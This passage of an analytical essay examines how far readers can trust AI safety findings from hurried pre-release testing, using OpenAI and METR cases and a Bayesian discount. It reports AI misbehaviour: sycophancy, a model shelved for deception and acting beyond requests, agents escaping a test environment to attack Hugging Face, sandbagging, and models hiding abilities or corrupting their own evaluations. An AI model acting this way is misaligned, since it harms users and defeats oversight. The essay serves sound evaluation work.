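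Exceptions are harder to spot because developers rarely call them that. Phrases such as "for this release" or "we plan to complete" can mean that a test the framework requires was unfinished at launch. Readers may want to check whether the developer explains who approved the exception and what would have made them refuse it. An exception for a repeat test of a minor update is much less worrying than one for the only test of a serious hazard.

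The most informative sign is probably an adverse result that the developer explains without a retest. Suppose a model does something deceptive, and the card attributes this to a confusing prompt. If that explanation is right, the behaviour should disappear when the testers fix the prompt. Rerunning the test might take an afternoon. If the developer didn't rerun it, a reader should treat the explanation as a guess and the original result as unresolved.

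It also matters who runs the retest. SecureBio's check of OpenAI's fix to GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence than OpenAI's confirmation of its GPT-5.5 fix, because OpenAI needed its own retest to succeed.

Doubts are especially easy to explain away when no number supports them. Some testers had doubts like this before OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A system card that quotes such doubts and describes how the developer resolved them is more convincing than one that reports only scores.

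If every correction in a card makes the model look safer, the testers may have rechecked only the results they disliked. Most set-up faults make a model look less capable, so even-handed checking should raise some capability scores as well as lower others. One or two corrections are too few to show a pattern, but six in the same direction would be hard to explain by chance.

A reader should check how long the reviewers had between the last important result and the decision to release. System cards rarely give these dates, even for a review as hurried as GPT-4o's, but an outside tester's report sometimes shows when its results reached the developer. Results that arrive two days before launch leave little time for anyone to disagree, rerun a test and still change the decision. The review is more credible if the card records a dissenting opinion or a change the reviewers demanded, because either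 shows they had enough time and authority to object.

All these signs are easier to find in a candid card. A developer that publishes its exceptions and awkward results will look worse than one that leaves them out, even if both handled them the same way. A short card with no visible problems therefore deserves less credit than a detailed one in which the developer reports several problems and shows how it tested its explanations.

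## Check what longer testing or public use later revealed

A finding can be right even if the system card shows all these signs of haste. Later testing or public use sometimes shows whether it was right. For each case, a reader needs to know who found what, and when, and then judge whether more time before launch would have revealed it.

Three OpenAI cases come closest to showing that a passing result from hurried testing was wrong, though all three are weaker evidence against short tests than they first appear. Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities late, a researcher questioned GPT-4o's persuasion rating after launch, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it.

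### GPT-4's late-found abilities

A person who tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities didn't emerge until two months into testing. The newspaper didn't name the abilities. Testers had up to six months with the model, as Windows Central also reported, so they found these abilities before launch.

OpenAI gave the testers enough time to find the problem. If it had stopped the tests after a few weeks, they would probably have missed these abilities, so the case is some of the most direct evidence that longer testing finds more.

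A test shorter than two months could still find such abilities. OpenAI hired about 50 academics and experts to test GPT-4, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Many of them probably had other jobs, so they may have done only a week or two of work over the two months. OpenAI may also have given them improved checkpoints along the way, so some of the abilities might not have been there at the start.

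Another team found much less through further testing. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes described testing whether the model could copy itself to a new server and earn money to keep running. The testers could not train the model further, so they corrected some of its mistakes by hand and sometimes chose the best of several answers. A person also browsed the web for it, because the team expected someone to build a browsing tool soon. ChatGPT had such tools by the time of the interview.

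Three months after the launch, Barnes said the team's efforts had still brought little improvement on the tasks it was worried about. The extra months made a difference for some hazards but apparently not for this one.

### GPT-4o's disputed persuasion score

According to a summary in Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests and learned only after launch that the model exceeded an internal limit on persuasion. A highly persuasive model could, for example, help someone spread a conspiracy theory or influence an election.

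Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, confirmed parts of this account with their own sources. One source said the safety teams had nine days, slightly more than the week the Washington Post reported. The teams had not finished or verified all their work by the launch, but their preliminary view was that the model was safe. A safety researcher later told colleagues that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion. OpenAI had rated it "medium", and its rules did not allow it to release a "high" model until safeguards lowered the rating.

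OpenAI acknowledged that some tests after the launch had given higher ratings, but it blamed a flaw in the tests' method and said "medium" was correct. It also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. That is weak evidence about persuasion, since people who have been talked into a false belief by a chatbot are unlikely to report it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published almost three months after the launch, explains the "medium" rating. Researchers tested whether GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's political opinions more than articles by professional writers did. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writers in three of 12 comparisons. This put it marginally above the threshold for medium risk, which OpenAI had set in advance. The card's section on persuasion does not mention the higher ratings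 or the flaw that OpenAI says caused them.

The two results are far apart, because a score would have to cross the whole medium range to go from barely "medium" to "high". Either one of the tests was badly wrong or they measured different things, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the later tests.

More time before launch would probably have helped. If the later rating was right, the researcher might have reached it before the release. If that rating was wrong, OpenAI could have found the flaw and published a corrected result. But an AI safety researcher outside the company told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before deployment, so a few extra days might only have produced another ambiguous score. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing new models for persuasion before release.

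OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-4o's voice functions, which gave it time to test them more thoroughly. It surveyed more than 3,800 people and checked their opinions again a week later, which would have been impossible in a one-week testing period. Conversations with the model had 65% of the effect on opinions that conversations with a person had, and OpenAI rated the voice functions as low risk.

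### The update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

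The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users to compare their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

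Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the good scores and decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

The case shows that OpenAI lacked an important test and overruled its testers' doubts. It alone doesn't show that testing time was short, because OpenAI doesn't say how long the tests took or mention a deadline. Two more weeks of the same tests would probably have given the same passing result.

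More A/B testing might even have strengthened the argument for release. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of rating to evaluate the result. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a model that flatters people can do well in both training and evaluation.

Extra time would have helped if somebody had used it to design and run a proper test of whatever had made the testers uneasy. A trial that followed the same users for longer might also have helped. In its first explanation, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

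Restoring the old version didn't completely solve the problem. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and the news aggregator Particle News reported that it did so partly to reduce risks from the model's ingratiating behaviour.

Signs of trouble appeared before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI executives received many puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. That month, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also published a study in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people used it more.

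Testers had noticed a hint of this attachment in 2024. OpenAI reports in the GPT-4o card that one person told the model, "This is our last day together", and says such behaviour needed study over longer periods. Another week or two before the launch would not have been enough for such a study.

### Hurried findings that held

Another hurried finding that held was OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o as low risk for autonomy, meaning its ability to act without human help. In 100 attempts, the model never completed the tasks that OpenAI used to test whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. After the launch, METR tried a simple agent based on GPT-4o on 86 tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the report on this test to August 7, 2024.

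New measurements that METR (2026) published in January put GPT-4o's time horizon at five to nine minutes, depending on the tasks and software. A model that fails half the time on ten-minute tasks is very unlikely to be able to run itself without help, so a longer test in May 2024 would almost certainly have led to the same conclusion about autonomy.

METR also re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, including some it had tested before release. Five of the results are below, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets.

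| Model | Earlier estimate, minutes | January 2026 estimate, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

All five new estimates are within the earlier intervals, but the estimate for a later version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its earlier interval. METR originally reported an estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, almost the same as the earlier figure in the table. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and that model's estimate hardly changed. The estimate for GPT-5, which METR could access four weeks before release, rose the most.

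However, this test is fairly easy to pass. The earlier interval for GPT-5 runs from just over one hour to almost five, so a later estimate could be very different and still fall inside it. A researcher at METR (2026), one of the method's main authors, has warned that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

The changes also provide little evidence about the effect of haste, because METR attributes them mainly to its new set of tasks and to random variation between runs. It had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours. GPT-5's higher estimate therefore doesn't show that METR would have found more in 2025 if it had spent longer on the original tasks. In March METR (2026) also corrected a statistical setting that had raised its estimates for the strongest models and lowered them for the weakest.

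METR's conclusion about risk matters more than the number of minutes. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that small improvements on the model were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from an AI copying itself and escaping human control. Three months later, it reached the same view of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, even though that model's time horizon could have been as high as 350 minutes. GPT-5's higher, revised estimate of 214 minutes is still well below that, so it would probably not have changed METR's verdict. But METR used similar methods for both judgements, so it may have missed the same thing both times.

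### Why the record cannot give a miss rate

Calculating the miss rate of hurried tests requires the number of hazards they found, not just the share of tests that later proved wrong.

Suppose hurried tests passed 20 models, and three of them later turned out to have one hazard each. If those were the only hazards, the tests missed 100% of them. If testers had also caught 27 hazards in other models, the tests missed 10% of the total. Outsiders would see three failures in both cases, because they rarely learn about everything that developers fixed before release.

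Even the number of failures is unreliable, because newspapers had more reason to report that GPT-4o might have exceeded a persuasion limit than to report that its low autonomy rating had held up. This uneven coverage makes hurried tests look worse than they are.

Patchy follow-up can make safety findings look more reliable than they are, because a pass that nobody has rechecked can be mistaken for one that held up. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited. Its January re-estimates covered 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some older models were no longer publicly available.

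Drug regulators can at least count later warnings and withdrawals. Heather Frase, a CSET researcher who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, called for a public ledger of incidents involving language models. Such a ledger would give a better count of visible failures, but it would miss hazards that nobody had noticed.

A model may pose a severe hazard without having caused any harm. One that could help someone make a biological weapon does no such damage until a person with the motive and means uses it. Millions of ordinary conversations are therefore good evidence about common problems such as flattery, which OpenAI recognised within a weekend, but very weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

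Fortune (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment that year and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This severe hazard appeared during testing, so it doesn't show that a short pre-release test had missed anything.

Long testing doesn't prevent every failure either. GPT-4o had been in public use for almost a year when OpenAI misjudged the April 2025 update. Barnes also said, after GPT-4's six months of testing, that people would sometimes find an unexpected ability in a model, such as converting text to and from the computer format Base64. That ability didn't worry the team, but the next unexpected one might be more harmful.

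To measure how much a deadline increases the share of hazards that testers miss, researchers would need to compare hurried and unhurried tests of similar models. The best-known cases don't allow this because the models differ in capability. Testers had far longer with GPT-4 than with the more capable o3. If o3 turned out to have more undetected hazards, the reason could be that testers had less time or that a stronger model has more abilities to find.

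## Credit what can make up for a short window

The public record can't show how often hurried tests miss hazards, so a developer can reasonably argue that its own short tests missed very little. It may have automated much of the work, started on an early checkpoint, or built a model that differs little from one it had already tested at length. Each of these affects the chance that the tests would have found a hazard. A developer may also promise to release the model gradually, which can reduce the harm from a missed hazard but is no reason to think the tests missed less.

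### Automated tests

Automation helps most with rare behaviour, because a program can run thousands of short conversations overnight.

Automated testing can make up for a short window only if somebody has already written a test for the hazard. More runs of OpenAI's automated tests would not have stopped the flattering GPT-4o update, for example, because none of those tests measured flattery. Automation therefore helps more with a familiar hazard, such as hacking, than with a new kind of behaviour. If every test in a system card also appeared in the previous one, automation may have saved time without expanding the range of hazards tested.

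Automated graders also make mistakes, and people need time to catch them. METR used a program based on GPT-5 to look for cheating in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's test runs. The program flagged 27 runs, but staff who read them judged only 14 to be cheating. METR scores cheating as failure, so accepting every flag would have made the model look less capable than it was. The program had caught 95% of known cases from other models. A similar check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, had caught only 79% of artificial examples, and all seven of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs it flagged were false alarms.

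A hurried team might also ask an AI model to repair the test software, and the available model that is best at programming may be the one under test. This could save days of set-up. But the model could introduce an error into the measurement of its own abilities, by accident or on purpose, and a team short of time is less likely to read its changes closely. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on an assurance that OpenAI was not using the model for critical safety or evaluation work.

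A developer that uses the model in this way can check the repairs by running the repaired software on an older model with a known score. If that score changes, the repair has changed the test. If the developer hasn't run this check, a reader should give it little credit for the time it saved.

### Tests on earlier checkpoints

OpenAI has supported outside tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. If testers have an early version for two months and the final one for five days, counting only the five days understates their work.

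METR combined checkpoints in this way on two programming tasks, a text-based adventure game and a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. It estimated that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. METR ran an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three times on each task and the final version twice on each, and all ten attempts failed. The early attempts more than doubled the evidence without using any of METR's short time with the final version.

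How much of the early work still counts depends on what the developer changed afterwards. A model's knowledge of biology probably doesn't change much in the last weeks of training, but its refusals can, as they did between the variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested. That change made the model safer, but a late change could just as easily weaken refusals.

Suppose tests on an early checkpoint have an 80% chance of revealing a hazard that is present, but there is a one in four chance that a hazard in the released model arose only in later training. The early tests then have a 60% chance of revealing the released model's hazard. More weeks with the early checkpoint can't raise this above 75%, because even perfect tests would miss a hazard that arose later.

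The easiest remedy is to rerun a sample of the tests on the final version. If the results match, the earlier work can count almost in full. The UK AI Security Institute's later confirmation of its Opus 4.6 results therefore deserves more credit than a developer's assurance that two versions are "basically identical". The developer can be wrong about this, as OpenAI's late warning of a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed.

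Testing several checkpoints can also show whether a behaviour is becoming more common. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment for deception and sabotage that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints and recent OpenAI models. If a behaviour increases from one checkpoint to the next, an acceptable result on the last one tested gives little reassurance about the version after it.

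### A small step from a tested model

When a new model closely resembles one that testers have already examined, the older results are also evidence about the new one. METR made this argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, building on its earlier judgement that "incremental" improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous. The two dangers were AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and AI that can acquire and defend the resources to run without human control.

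METR defined an incremental step as a gain in ability no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design, tools or access. It then had to show only that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such a step, which takes much less work than assessing a model from scratch. The model's time horizon was about 18% longer than GPT-5's. METR's own impressions and the other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared also suggested a mild improvement.

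METR next estimated how capable OpenAI's models could become over the following six months, because a company may use a dangerous model internally before releasing it. The estimate combined uncertainty in the current time horizon with uncertainty in the growth rate, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had equally capable models 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the projection for April 2026 was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR used 20 hours as a cautious upper limit and argued that even a model at that level was unlikely to pose either danger, partly because AI agents do worse in messy real situations than in tests. For example, earlier agents could solve hour-long programming problems but still make catastrophic mistakes when running a vending machine.

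The argument can still hold if the measurements are moderately wrong. When METR counted cheating as success and left out seven faulty tasks, the time horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR said this still seemed far from concerning. But the argument is less secure near the top of that interval, because a model there could easily pass the 20-hour limit within six months.

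METR's assessment also depends on what OpenAI told it. METR sent the company a list of questions on November 5 and received the most important answers five days later. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. It also said it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.

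OpenAI may have answered honestly and still been wrong. An answer of "no known evidence" is reassuring only to the extent that somebody has looked for it, and five days is a short time to find out what every team in a large company knows. METR cautioned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR's conclusion also leaves out the most worrying case, a break in the trend. METR assumed there would be no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing, but said it could not rule these out. It had been making such projections for only about eight months. It also acknowledged that defining an incremental step by the resulting ability risks being circular, since testers must measure that ability before they know whether the step was small. In future, it planned to define steps by inputs such as time and computing.

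Trends can change while people are relying on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A claim that the next model will be a small step therefore needs fresh measurements, although this estimate doesn't refute METR's six-month forecast for OpenAI, which concerned another company.

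A new model's similarity to an earlier one is weaker evidence about its behaviour than about its broad abilities. METR did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or its possible use for weapons or persuasion, so its argument doesn't cover those hazards. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o was also a small step from a well-known model, but it changed how the model treated its users within days.

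Evidence from earlier testing also gets weaker with each update. If a developer tests one model for months and then releases five small updates, each after a few days of testing, the fifth may differ a great deal from the original model. A reader should therefore compare a new model with the last one that testers examined thoroughly, which may not be its immediate predecessor.

### Release in stages

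A developer can give a model to a small group of users, watch for problems and then expand access. This can expose rare failures much faster than testing before launch. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 3,000 conversations has about a 3% chance of including a failure. If the first users have a million conversations, they will encounter about ten failures, and a monitoring program that detects half will probably report about five.

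Staged release can reveal failures that testing missed, but only after they have reached real people. That may be tolerable if the model flatters someone and the developer can restore the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but not if the model has explained how to make a biological weapon, because nobody can take that knowledge back. A developer also can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A reader should give credit for staged release only where the developer can notice the harm in time and reverse it.

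Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may come from a company's own use of a model, often long before release. It cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as an incident that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught. A cautious public release would also have come too late to prevent it.

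None of this makes the original finding more likely to be true. If the tests had a one in three chance of detecting a hazard, they had that chance whether the company then released the model to a thousand people or a billion. Someone can reasonably accept a gradual launch while remaining just as unsure that the model is safe. The exception is a finding that the safeguards are sufficient, because limited access may be one of the safeguards.

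If the first stage goes well, it provides new evidence about hazards that ordinary use can reveal. The developer can then publish an updated finding, but a plan to collect this evidence does not strengthen a finding made before launch.

### A launch date that can move

A movable launch date matters most because it affects what people can do with a bad result. Better tests may produce more warnings, but reviewers can do little with a late warning unless the date can move to allow a retest. Five days with a real option to extend may be better than ten without one, since testers can keep going when they find something odd.

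Outsiders can rarely see whether a release date could have moved, but they may learn that a company has cancelled a launch. If a company releases every model it tests, outsiders learn nothing about the test results from a release. Suppose three of ten models have a hazard, and the company cancels two of those three and releases the other eight. Only one in eight released models then has the hazard, compared with three in ten if the company had released them all. Cancelled launches add credibility only if the company cancels because of the hazard rather than at random.

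On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

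This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests could detect such behaviour and that its leaders would act on the result close to a launch. It should raise confidence in OpenAI's other findings about deception from around the same time, if the company used similar tests and standards. It is weaker evidence about findings on biology or hacking, which depend on different tests.

One refusal to release a model doesn't show how often OpenAI would refuse. Outsiders don't know how badly GPT-6.1 Astra did, or how many other models were released despite troubling results. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported the decision but noted that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. If Astra's failures were obvious, stopping it shows little about how OpenAI would handle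 a subtle or disputed result, the kind that short testing tends to produce.

The refusal may also have been easier than it looks. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it already had a new model to sell. Dropping an update probably hurt its business less than delaying a long-awaited flagship would have. AI companies were also under unusual scrutiny that month, after the Hugging Face attack and public calls by their own leaders to slow development. A company might choose differently when it has more to lose and fewer people are watching. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not rest solely on a company's voluntary process.

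Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the cause. That warning applies to the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released seven weeks later. A good score on the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed would be less convincing than a good score on tests OpenAI had not used in training. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra can't show whether OpenAI fixed the cause, because they were about biology.

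The decision is very weak evidence about OpenAI's practice in 2024, because it came more than two years later, after the company had changed its safety framework and its head of safety systems. OpenAI may have become stricter partly because of criticism over GPT-4o, in which case the refusal would be a sign of improvement and wouldn't show that the earlier tests were adequate. The fallback version that OpenAI prepared for the GPT-4o launch is better evidence that it would have acted on a bad result at the time, although that plan kept the launch date fixed.

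### Evaluators inside the company

The launch date limits outside evaluators much less if they are already working inside the company when the final checkpoint arrives. These embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR. The six-member team can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provides the team with equipment and workspace but can require some redactions.

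Continuous access solves several of the problems with short windows. Evaluators can prepare their software before the final version exists, so they spend fewer days on set-up. They can follow a model through training and see whether an early result still applies. They can also question staff and look at internal records, which would let them check assurances like those METR had to take on trust for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

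Assessments don't have to be tied to a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a fixed period.

Deeper access has already led METR to question a published finding. METR's staff read a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive unpublished data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator with only a finished model and a week to test it would have found it very hard to judge whether the model had crossed that threshold.

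The review was part of METR's wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about fifteen interviews with staff for that study and assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it for just over eleven weeks. That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, far more than a few days of testing before launch allow.

But readers can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion would be most useful in those cases. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement instead. That judgement deserves some weight because METR was willing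 to disagree with Anthropic in public and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

When a House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused while acknowledging that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, December 4, asking for a confidential copy within a week. Confidential disclosure would let someone else check the reasoning without helping Anthropic's competitors. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects more broadly that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

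OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16 the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

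Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for evaluators embedded at OpenAI. In its first phase, METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but problems in other runs are outside its scope. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

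Apollo is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions, so readers can distinguish a clean result from a question Apollo had no chance to answer. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. That seems right, since few employees work under such limits, but the access is still much better than a week with a finished model.

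A fixed term can also recreate the deadline problem. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks may end before the next important model is ready. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate concerns. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with a company's right to require redactions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no agreed standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

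Access also doesn't give evaluators the power to delay a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. A reader should check whether the evaluators reported before the release and whether the company waited for them. OpenAI signed its four agreements one day before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, so they add almost nothing to the findings it published for that model.

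## Calculate the discount

A reader who has estimated what the tests could have caught can calculate how much a pass should change their mind. The calculation takes one line, and most mistakes in it come from counting the same fact twice.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule gives the new odds once some evidence has come in. Applied to a model that has passed its tests, it is:

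odds of a hazard after a pass = prior odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

The prior odds come from the prior, the reader's credence that the model has the hazard, based on everything they know except the test result. The detection probability is d, so 1 − d is the miss rate, the chance that a model with the hazard passes the tests. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that a model without the hazard fails them, so 1 − f is the chance that it passes. Odds are converted back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds.

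Doctors use the same rule. They call d the sensitivity of a test, 1 − f its specificity, and (1 − d) / (1 − f) its negative likelihood ratio. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* explains that a ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative. A ratio near zero means a negative result almost rules the disease out.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real hazard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have the hazard, so the prior is 10%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the tests wrongly flag 45 of the 900 harmless models and pass the other 855. With the 80% detection probability assumed earlier for twenty days of testing, they catch 80 of the hazardous models and miss 20. Of the 875 models that pass, 20 have the hazard, which is 2.3%.

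Five days of testing has a 33% chance of detecting the hazard, so it misses 67 of the hazardous models. These make up 7.3% of the 922 models that pass. A reader should therefore be 92.7% confident in the safety finding after the short test, compared with 97.7% after the long one, which is a discount of five percentage points.

Lenient reviewers make the five-day test slightly worse. If they explain away a quarter of all alarms, true and false alike, the detection probability falls to about 25% and the false-alarm rate to just under 4%. The chance of a hazard after a pass rises by less than a percentage point, to 8.0%, because the test raises few true alarms in the first place. The same leniency would do more harm to the 20-day test, which raises more true alarms, nearly doubling the chance of a hazard after a pass from 2.3% to 4.4%.

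### The same tests with other priors

| Prior chance of a hazard | After a 20-day pass | After a five-day pass | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 5 points |
| 40% | 12% | 32% | 20 points |

The tests are the same in every row, but the discount in the last row is 40 times the discount in the first. Short testing matters most when people already had good reason to suspect the hazard. If a model is barely more capable than one that has been in public use for a year, five days of testing may be plenty. If its predecessor almost reached a danger threshold, there is still nearly a one in three chance that the new model has crossed it after passing five days of tests.

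A small discount can still matter if the harm would be severe. In the top row, the chance of a hazard more than triples, from about two in 1,000 to seven in 1,000. Few people would care about that increase if the hazard were a tendency to flatter users, but more might if it were the ability to help someone start an epidemic.

Haste multiplies the odds of a hazard by the same factor in every row. The odds after the five-day pass are about 3.4 times the odds after the 20-day pass, because the miss rate is 67% instead of 20%. Two people who disagree about the prior can therefore still agree about how much the deadline weakened the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives this as one reason scientists try to design experiments with known likelihoods, since any remaining dispute must then be about the priors.

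Nobody can decide whether to rely on a model without some view of how likely the hazard was to begin with, but reporting only the likelihood ratio is a good way to publish an estimate. The biostatistician Richard Royall argued that scientific evidence should consist only of likelihoods, because priors are usually unknown or personal. On this view, which some statisticians share, a reader should report a ratio of 0.21 for the long test and 0.71 for the short one, and let others choose the prior. These ratios still involve guesswork, because the detection probability of an AI safety test is about as uncertain as the prior.

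### How far the discount can go

As the detection probability falls, the chance of a hazard after a pass rises from 2.3% towards 10%, the estimate before the test. It goes no higher, because a useless test doesn't change the estimate. Learning that a test was rushed is therefore a reason to discount some or all of its reassurance, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. Someone who thought a hazard was 10% likely before reading about a rushed pass, and 30% likely afterwards, has made a mistake or is relying on some other fact.

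A pass would raise the chance of a hazard only if hazardous models passed more often than harmless ones, which could happen if a capable model recognised the test and hid its ability. But harmless models pass 95% of the time in this example, so even if hazardous ones always passed, the chance of a hazard would rise only to 10.5%.

The more important exception is when the rush also reduced the work on safeguards. This makes the model itself more likely to have a hazard, so the prior has to rise. If the reader raises it from 10% to 15%, the chance of a hazard after a five-day pass is 11%, which is still higher than the original prior.

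OpenAI's o1 may be an example. One source told Kahn and colleagues that the company's post-training team, which makes a model more helpful and safer, was still refining o1 after OpenAI released a preview. The team normally finishes this work before launch. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee replied that the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safeguards. A reader who believes the source should raise the prior for hazards that post-training would have reduced, such as a willingness to answer harmful questions, but has much less reason to raise it for hazards that come from knowledge the model had before post-training.

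### Count each fact once

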